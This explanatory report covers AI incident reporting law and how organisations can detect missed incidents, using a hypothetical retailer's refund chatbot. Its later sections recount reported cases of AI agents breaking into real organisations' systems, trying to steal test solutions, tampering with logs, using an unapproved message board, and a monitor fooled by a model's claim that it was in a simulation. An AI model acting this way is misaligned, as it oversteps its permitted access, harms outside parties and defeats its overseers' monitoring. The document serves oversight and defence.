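In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The defendant was the company's former head of human resources. The duty normally covers only the officer's own area, but it includes reporting serious warning signs upwards. About five weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem once they knew of it.

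A case about the software company SolarWinds shows that a board can oversee cybersecurity poorly without being liable. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's updates, which went to thousands of customers. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack was discovered. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022. It found that the board had given the subject to committees, one of which had received a briefing, and that a poor reporting system was not evidence of bad faith. The shareholders' failure to show that the company had broken the law also counted against them.

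Lawyers who advise boards on AI usually reason by analogy from these cases, starting with whether AI is mission critical for the company. For a maker of driverless cars, the safety of the driving software almost certainly is. The retailer could sell shoes without a chatbot, so a claim over the refund fault alone would be weak. The claim would be stronger if the chatbot had misled customers in breach of consumer law and directors had knowingly left it running. Under the McDonald's ruling, the executive in charge of the company's AI would also have to report serious warnings upwards, even if the board had never asked for them.

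The resulting advice is to give a committee responsibility for AI, put the subject on the agenda at fixed intervals, require managers to report serious incidents, and record the discussion in the minutes. A board that does this will rarely face a claim that it had no reporting system. But the same minutes can support the other kind of claim, that directors knew of a problem and did not act. If the retailer's report lists five unmonitored systems every quarter for two years, and one of them then causes serious harm, shareholders will be able to use the minutes to show when the directors learned it was unmonitored.

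## Reporting incidents outside the organisation

The notice to directors about the refund fault gave the head of legal until noon the next day to work out whether the retailer must notify anyone outside the company. The laws written specifically for AI almost certainly don't require it, because they cover the developers of the most powerful models and, in the EU, systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Other laws can still apply. If the assistant had shown one customer's address to another, UK and EU data protection law would give the retailer 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

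### When the clock starts

Those 72 hours run from when the retailer becomes aware of the breach, not from the breach itself. Most deadlines for AI incidents work the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If an organisation doesn't look for incidents, the reporting period may never begin.

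The Philadelphia homicide tip probably met no law's reporting threshold, because it harmed nobody, but it shows that a company can meet a deadline counted from discovery long after the incident itself. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model sent the tip, and would still have met a 15-day deadline of this kind.

A deadline that runs from awareness also gives companies a reason not to look. A developer that searches its old logs takes on duties and legal risks that a less careful competitor avoids. US rules on breaches of health data address this by starting the clock on the first day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. What any employee knows counts as the organisation's knowledge, unless that employee committed the breach. A similar rule for the refund fault would start the clock on the third day, when the first support worker wrote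 her ticket, instead of in the sixth week.

SB 53 has no such rule and doesn't define "discovering". Courts might also struggle to apply such a rule to AI, because reasonable diligence depends on an accepted standard of monitoring, and NIST's researchers found none. The cautious course for the retailer is to record when an employee first noticed something wrong and count the reporting period from then.

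### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer; deployers must also pass on what they find | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | In practice, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Now |
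| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Now |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer of a frontier model | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after learning of it; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | From 1 January 2027 |

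EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay includes the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report their incidents will have little effect until those dates.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. They require incident reports from developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold in SB 53 is ten times that amount. The Act sets no deadline in days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious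 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model played a part.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent could break into a company's servers without causing any of these. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. It also reports that the AI Office has opened an investigation after judging one of OpenAI's reports insufficient.

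The three US state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, have converged. An earlier version of New York's law tied reportable incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version adopts California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows both. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, puts Illinois's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

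### What counts as an incident in California

With three states using nearly the same definition, its wording matters. A critical safety incident in SB 53 is any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
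3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Gomez and colleagues, who tested triage rules against ten incidents, write that the first condition covers theft of weights that results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage". They use the wrong one of the statute's two definitions. The wording about property appears in the Labor Code, where it helps determine which employees the law's whistleblower rules protect. The definition for reports to the state requires death or bodily injury, so the first condition would not apply if a thief used stolen weights to empty a few thousand bank accounts.

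The paper's broader criticism still holds after the correction because the reporting duty is narrower than described in the paper. However, the law's best-known thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, apply only to the second condition, and a single injury is enough under the first and third.

Only the fourth condition can be met without actual harm. It still wouldn't cover a coding agent that deletes a test and reports success, unless the deception was aimed at the developer's controls and suggested a risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments has clearly met the states' definition.

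### Whether monitoring duties close the gap

A reporting deadline works better if the law also makes organisations look for incidents. The AI Act goes furthest in requiring this. Article 72 will require developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, deployers will have to monitor the systems according to the developer's instructions, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell the developer and the authorities about any serious incident immediately. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers could then no longer defend an empty incident register by saying that nobody had looked. But the developer's instructions may require little monitoring, and the bank does not have to comply until December 2027.

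California takes an indirect approach. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it identifies critical safety incidents. If it promises to search its logs every week and doesn't, it breaks the law even if it never finds an incident. If it promises only "appropriate monitoring", a violation would be much harder to prove. The maximum fine for a developer this large is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law's penalty clause doesn't mention them.

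The EU code asks its signatories to check sources beyond their own logs, such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents. This would help companies find faults that leave no obvious trace internally. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors would learn more by planting a few test incidents and checking whether the developer finds them than by reading its policies.

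These duties narrow the gap for a few developers. Nothing in them makes the retailer read its refund conversations.

### What Washington is asking for

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test environment, according to Fischer and Presta. But in October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage fast. Within days, according to Hoefer, it had given Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, the job of designing a reporting process. Until that process exists, companies can't tell what point "immediately" is measured from or how certain they should be before they report.

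The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month is more specific, but voluntary. It sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access they need; send their network traffic through a monitored gateway; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors | Don't rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems |
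| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. shutting down undesired activity | Keep logs that nobody can quietly alter; reconstruct what the agent did |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before the agent resumes work | Have executives learn the risks before they approve a restart |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties; 9. notice to government; 10. public information | Share near misses as well as incidents |

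The practices cover much more than reporting, which is sensible because a company with poor evidence has little to report. Companies will find the warning about AI monitors hard to follow. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read.

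The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers of highly capable agents. The retailer's assistant is not a highly capable agent, but the retailer could adopt the practices on evidence and restarts at little cost.

### What reaches the public

Recent disclosures, even voluntary ones, have often been late. After one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

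An organisation can avoid OpenAI's mistake by sending a short first notice and correcting it later. The law often allows this. SB 53 lets developers amend a report as they learn more, and UK and EU data protection law lets organisations supply details in stages. In the first notice, the organisation needs to explain what happened, whether it has stopped and what the recipient should check, but it can explain the cause later.

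Reports to a regulator may never become public. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, but these won't show which company had which problem. Johnson reports that many researchers at the frontier companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. If this opinion is even roughly right, the public knows of only a small share of the escapes.

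Public databases of AI incidents can't make up for missing reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database, which collects cases largely from the press, against official records from California. The state requires companies testing driverless cars to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers divided the course of a type of AI incident into six phases, based on how health agencies track epidemics, and compared the phases they inferred from the database alone with those in the official data.

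They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of labels match only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they match perfectly. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.062. If chance alone would make the labels match 40% of the time, for example, they matched about 44% of the time. An analyst using the database would have learned almost nothing about which phase driverless-car incidents were in. But experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics had missed.

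Abraham and colleagues explain that a count of published incidents depends on how widely people use a technology, reporting delays and media attention, as well as the rate of harm. Their test covers one industry and compares phases, so it can't show what fraction of incidents is missing from the database. But it gives a company good reason not to treat a year with little press coverage as evidence that its own systems are safe. For deepfakes, the researchers had no official records to check against. They found a rise in March 2022 that had lasted 43 months, but they point out that even a reliable estimate achieves little without an institution that can act on it.

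### GovAI's proposals

The public learned of the recent break-ins from AI companies, the victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had incident reporting laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites this as evidence of gaps in those laws. Its examples include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold.

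Its first proposal is to make developers report near misses, which, according to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI law requires. Developers would then have to report stolen weights or a loss of control without waiting for an injury. This would also help with what Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry, where the developer is usually the only one who can see a danger before it causes harm but has the least incentive to report it.

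GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California already does this in part. Its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The laws described in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) include similar summaries. The main obstacle to reporting in these states is therefore the high threshold for harm, and adding internal use to the law without also adding near misses would probably bring in few extra reports.

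GovAI also proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator. SB 53 does not set how long developers must keep logs of what their models do, so a company could lawfully delete the only record of an incident before anyone discovered it, and the reporting period would never start. Tracing would also help, because the victim could contact the operator.

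GovAI recommends that a sufficiently serious incident or near miss be followed by an independent investigation, a plan to fix the failure, a check that the developer has carried out the plan, and a way to share the lessons with other companies. It also proposes trying out safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

### Lawsuits, secrets and small firms

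A candid report can hurt the company that writes it. As Hoefer points out, it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove. A lawyer may advise the engineers to write less, or not to investigate at all. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but this only partly helps, because SB 53 offers no immunity and lets the Attorney General, who enforces the law, pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government.

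IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours for this reason. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. However, a company could report an incident to escape responsibility for it. One solution is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A US law from 2005 keeps the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations out of most lawsuits, while injured patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI would protect engineers' frank accounts of their mistakes but leave the logs available to courts.

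Even with that protection, incidents that nobody recognises would go unreported. US hospitals had the protection in 2018 and still missed about half of the harm events in the health inspectorate's sample.

Reports can also expose weaknesses to attackers. A description of how an agent escaped its test environment may help someone else's agent do the same, and the California Legislature cited this kind of risk as its reason for keeping the reports confidential. But secrecy also stops other developers from fixing the same flaw. A developer could send the details to a regulator and affected companies immediately, then publish a general account after the repair, as security researchers commonly do with software bugs. Who receives the reports also matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and discusses the differences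 between systems run by regulators and those run by other agencies, and the roles of mandatory and voluntary reports.

Small firms have a different objection, that reporting takes too much work. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says that too narrow a definition misses threats, too wide a one creates needless work, and too complicated a one delays the response. Suppose a law required deployers to report every near miss, and the retailer's filter stopped ten wrong refund promises a day. At an hour per report, the paperwork would take 3,650 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs, and the regulator would receive 3,650 descriptions of the same fault. A single report on the fault, with a count of the near misses, would take an hour and be more useful.

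California avoids most of this burden by covering only models above its computing threshold, though its legislature expects that smaller developers' models may need rules later. This seems a reasonable place to start, because a regulator can investigate a few dozen detailed reports. But most deployers still have no duty to report AI incidents as such, so whether anyone outside hears of a fault like the retailer's will depend on customers, journalists and the company's willingness to disclose it.

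## Testing the chain and searching for missed incidents

A company can disclose only the incidents it has found, and an empty incident register is poor evidence that none occurred. In the invented chain, 27% of incidents reach an assessor who recognises them. If the retailer had five incidents in a year, there would be about a one in five chance that its register was empty (0.73^5 ≈ 0.21). The head of internal audit can learn more from four checks: searching old records for a newly discovered kind of fault, planting faults to see whether anyone catches them, rehearsing an escalation with the people on duty, and comparing what independent sources have found.

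### The Hugging Face break-in and the searches that followed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, they were trying to steal the test solutions. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and later let outsiders investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises what he and two METR staff members found. Between 7 and 13 July, OpenAI's defined incident period, about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board. Agents also tried to tamper with logs, so an organisation can rely on old records only if the system they describe could not have changed them.

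Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July the company had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest of these had gone unrecognised since April. Anthropic notified all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

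PyPI, a public repository of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package less than an hour after one of the models published it. But the detection did not lead anyone to Anthropic, whose model had made the package. Anthropic learned of the package from its own transcripts in July.

Anthropic used an AI agent in its first search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September.

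On 9 October, Anthropic described four further kinds of unintended action, which it considers much less severe. One was submitting sensitive forms on real websites, such as the Philadelphia tip and the 20 visa applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that one application dated from May and the other 19 from August, and that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October.

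| What happened | When | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 7 to 13 July | OpenAI announced it on 21 July | 14 days from the start of that period to the announcement |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic searched 141,006 runs | Three to four months for the earliest |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems | January | Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed | About seven months |
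| A Claude model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic told the State Department | Over four months from the first application to the notification |

On 4 August an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs. The model's actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

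These discoveries changed how Anthropic runs its tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, introduced checks that a closed environment really is closed, and added monitoring that can intervene during a run. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. The visa applications also prompted the first action of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

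### Searching old records

Anthropic's incomplete first search suggests starting with a list of all the records that exist. Investigators can then report, for example, "we searched 118 of 120 days, and the other two are missing", which is more useful than "we found nothing else".

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

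Finding known incidents again is a sensible test of a search, but four are too few to show much. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it widened the search. The result covers only incidents of similar or worse severity. A model had already filed all 20 visa applications by the time Anthropic published the result.

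The retailer can search in the same way at a much smaller scale. Suppose a support worker discovers that the assistant has promised a customer a free replacement, a kind of incident nobody had thought to look for. The retailer keeps the full text of conversations for 120 days, so it has 2.4 million to search. A keyword filter might pick out 2% of them, or 48,000. If a model judge wrongly flags 1% of those, staff have about 480 false alerts to read, which takes eight hours at a minute each. If the filter catches 90% of the real cases and the judge catches 90% of those, the search finds 81%.

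The retailer could not have found an incident as old as Anthropic's January break-in, because it would have deleted the text months earlier. It could still search the fields it keeps for two years, such as tool calls and version numbers. These may show which version was running when complaints rose, but they won't show what the assistant told a customer.

News of an incident at another organisation should also prompt a search. Nothing in Anthropic's own records had raised an alarm, but it looked because OpenAI had announced a problem. When another shop's chatbot makes the news for inventing discounts, a retailer can take a day to check whether its own has done the same.

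### Planting known faults

To test the chain, the head of internal audit can write conversations in which the assistant promises an unapproved refund, add them to the logs that the monitors read, keep a private list of them, and follow each one. Suppose he plants 40. The logs keep a complete record of 36, the monitors flag 22 of those, assessors recognise 11 as incidents, and 8 reach the owner on time. The monitors missed 14 of 36, but the assessors dismissed 11 of 22, a larger share, so the retailer should probably start by giving the assessors better guidance, which is also cheaper than new software.

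A perfect score on a small test can mislead. If the monitors catch all 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because monitors with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20. Planted faults also tend to be easier to spot than real ones, since the person writing them knows what is wrong. Copying the wording of real incidents and including some that staff originally missed can make the test more realistic.

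Anthropic did something similar when it ran its monitors on the transcripts of the three break-ins it had found in July. Its new monitors, which can stop a run while it is happening, caught the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the incidents, which makes the result less impressive. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed one of the three. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in that transcript, because the model kept writing in its reasoning (the notes a model makes for itself as it works) that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

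Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. An organisation could therefore run such a monitor twice, with the reasoning and without it.

The auditor can use the private list of planted faults to remove them from the incident statistics afterwards and to stop anyone from paying a fictitious customer. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. Nobody should plant a threat to life in a queue where a reviewer might call the police.

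### Rehearsing with the people on duty

A planted fault may never get far enough to test the later links, so the retailer also needs to rehearse them directly. At 7 p.m. on a Sunday, the head of internal audit starts one drill by opening a test case in which the assistant has shown a customer someone else's address. That is a Level 3 incident, so he, the operations director and the head of legal all have to respond within an hour. He records when each message went out, who accepted it, whether a stand-in was needed, and how long it took to switch off refund answers.

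Talking through an imaginary case in a meeting helps settle who decides what, but it won't reveal that the duty manager's password has expired or that the director's phone is silent on Sundays. The drill should therefore involve whoever is on the rota that evening, including the agency worker who started last week, and they should press the actual shutdown switch. A ten-minute shutdown would cost the retailer about £20 in staff time, based on about seven refund conversations in an average ten minutes at £3 each.

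The supplier should take part in the drill as well. Anthropic attributes the internet access behind its July incidents to a misunderstanding with the firm that had built the tests, and neither company knew about it until the review. The retailer can call its supplier's incident contact and ask which of the two companies would notice if the model changed overnight. If each expects the other to notice, the drill has found a gap before an incident did.

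A drill should also include writing the first notice to the people affected. Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after it identified the incidents, with a weekend in between. The retailer may find that it can switch off refund answers in four minutes but needs two days to agree on the notice.

### Estimating how many incidents everyone missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching some more. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, they infer that the first catch was about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of incidents if two sources look for them separately.

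Suppose that in one year the retailer's monitors find 30 incidents, people report 20, and 6 appear on both lists. The monitors found 6 of the 20 that people reported, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, then their 30 finds are 30% of the total:

estimated total = (found by monitors × reported by people) ÷ found by both = (30 × 20) ÷ 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different incidents (30 + 20 − 6), so an estimated 56 were on neither.

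That figure is rough because it depends heavily on the small number of incidents in the overlap. If the true total is 100, chance could easily produce an overlap anywhere from 3 to 9, which would give estimates from 200 down to 67. The retailer could pool two years of data to get a larger overlap, provided it hasn't changed its monitors much during that time.

The formula also assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that people are equally likely to report an incident whether or not the monitors find it. This is seldom true, because some incidents are easy for both monitors and people to notice. In the next example, the true total is 100 incidents, and the two sources are independent within each kind of incident.

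| Kind of incident | Actual number | Found by monitors | Reported by people | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Quiet | 60 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 20 | 11 |

With 11 incidents on both lists, the formula gives a total of about 55 when the true total is 100. The retailer would believe it had missed 16 incidents when it had missed 61. Estimating each kind of incident separately would solve this in theory, but usually no quiet incidents will appear on both lists, and the formula can't produce an estimate without overlap because it divides by the number of shared incidents.

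Dependence can also raise the estimate. If engineers fix what the monitors find before customers notice, people will never report those incidents. The overlap might then shrink to 2, and the estimate would rise to 300. Poor matching has the same effect, because a clerk who misses that an alert and a complaint concern the same incident counts two incidents and no overlap. The conversation number attached to each report prevents most of these mistakes.

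For AI faults, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high, because both people and software tend to miss fluent wrong answers. The method also can't count incidents that neither source could ever have found. It is therefore safer to treat the result as a rough minimum. An estimate of 56 missed incidents is a good reason to improve detection, and even an estimate of 5 would not be a good reason to stop improving it.

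A third source helps to check the assumption that the sources are independent. The retailer could use the accountant's review of goodwill payments, which depends on neither the monitors nor anyone's willingness to report. If comparing the sources in pairs gives estimated totals of 100, 95 and 40 incidents, and the overlaps are large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, at least one pair is not independent.

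### What tests and internal use can show about customer service

The 2026 discoveries all come from tests or from developers' own use of their models, so they can't be used to estimate how often a customer's system misbehaves. Rates vary widely even between tests. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while the UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43, or about 1 in 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and counted a wider range of actions.

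Both sets of tests also told the model to attack something, with the usual safeguards off. Anthropic ran its safeguards on the transcripts of the three break-ins it had found in July. The cyberattack filters in its released models would have blocked all three, and the filter that checks risky actions in its programming tool would have stopped two. Such break-ins are therefore probably much rarer in ordinary use. However, impossible tasks and unclear authority seem to provoke this behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often customers create those conditions.

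Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on deploying agents, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Nobody can calculate an incident rate from these without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

Anthropic didn't notice the incidents for months because nobody had looked for them, even though it had complete transcripts, skilled engineers and full control of the records. The same could happen to other deployers, most of which have thinner records and fewer people to read them. Anthropic says its pre-release audits also gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tested behaviour in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

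### What to measure, and how people can game it

Four measures cover most of the chain, but people can improve the numbers on all four without making anything safer. The measures are time to detect, the share of incidents found internally, the share escalated on time, and the number of near misses per incident.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Count from the first complaint instead of from the faulty update | The logs from before the complaint |
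| Share found internally | Credit a customer's complaint to the support worker who took the call | Who noticed first, in any channel |
| Share escalated on time | Rate cases one level too low, or start the clock late | A sample that internal audit rates again |
| Near misses per incident | Record trivial events, or call incidents near misses | Whether the output reached a customer |

Accurate incident counts can also mislead, because they can rise when detection improves. Suppose the retailer's true number of incidents falls from 100 a year to 80, while the share it detects rises from 20% to 50%. It will record 40 incidents a year instead of 20, even though the system has become safer. Planted faults can help show whether an increase comes from better detection or more incidents. If the share of planted faults that staff and monitors catch has also risen from 20% to 50%, better detection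 is probably the cause.

Time to detect covers only the incidents that somebody found, so searching for old incidents can make the figure worse. Anthropic's longest known delay for a break-in rose from under four months to about seven when it discovered the January incident. If it had stopped looking in July, the figure would have stayed under four months. The retailer can avoid discouraging such searches by reporting the incidents they find on a separate line.

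The ratio of near misses to incidents is the hardest of the four measures to interpret. A high ratio may mean that filters and attentive staff stop most faults before they reach customers, or that the system produces many faults. If the ratio falls from 3 to 1, people may have stopped reporting near misses, or a filter may have stopped working. The ratio is mainly useful as a reason to ask what changed. Counting every repeat of the same blocked fault would inflate it, so the retailer should count those repeats as a single near miss.

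None of these figures should determine the owner's bonus, because she supplies much of the data behind them and the easiest way to improve most of them is to record less. The share of planted faults caught is harder to manipulate, as long as internal audit chooses the faults and she doesn't know which ones they are.

### Asking why nobody saw it sooner

To review detection, investigators start from the earliest trace the fault left and ask, at each later point, who could have noticed it and why they didn't. Reviews after an incident usually concentrate instead on what caused the fault. The retailer's head of internal audit might find the following.

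| Date | What happened | Why nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The update went live, and the log recorded promises without approval numbers | No rule compared the two |
| 7 October | A support worker wrote "bot told her she'd get her money back" and closed the ticket | She could pay the customer but had nowhere to report the fault |
| By 11 October | Five colleagues had written similar tickets | Nobody counted tickets by topic |
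| 16 November | An accountant asked about goodwill payments | The owner switched off refund answers that morning |

The retailer took 42 days to detect the fault, but one of its employees had seen it after two. If it had acted on her ticket that day, it would have avoided about 390 of the 420 false promises and saved roughly £47,000. A faster monitor would have helped, but so would a button in the ticketing tool, and the button costs far less. A review of the update alone would have led the retailer to add a few refund questions to its tests, and the next fault could have gone unreported in the same way.

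If the support worker fears punishment for describing what she did, the second row of the table will stay blank. Anthropic took a similar approach with its evaluation partner, working on the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also listed what could have revealed the problem earlier, including checking internet access before the tests began, monitoring them live, and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

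Early explanations of an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' behaviour, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own accounts. The retailer could set a date, perhaps six weeks after each serious incident, to review its first explanation.

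The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to let independent researchers lead, or at least check, the investigation in the most serious cases. How much they can find depends on their access. At OpenAI, the three investigators had six days on the premises in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the opening of their report. They write that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. The retailer doesn't need anything so elaborate, but someone other than the assistant's owner should lead the review.

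Each review should end with a named person, a date and a test. If the retailer adds a rule that compares promised refunds with approval numbers, the head of internal audit can plant the October fault again a month later, on a Sunday, and see how long news of it takes to reach the owner.
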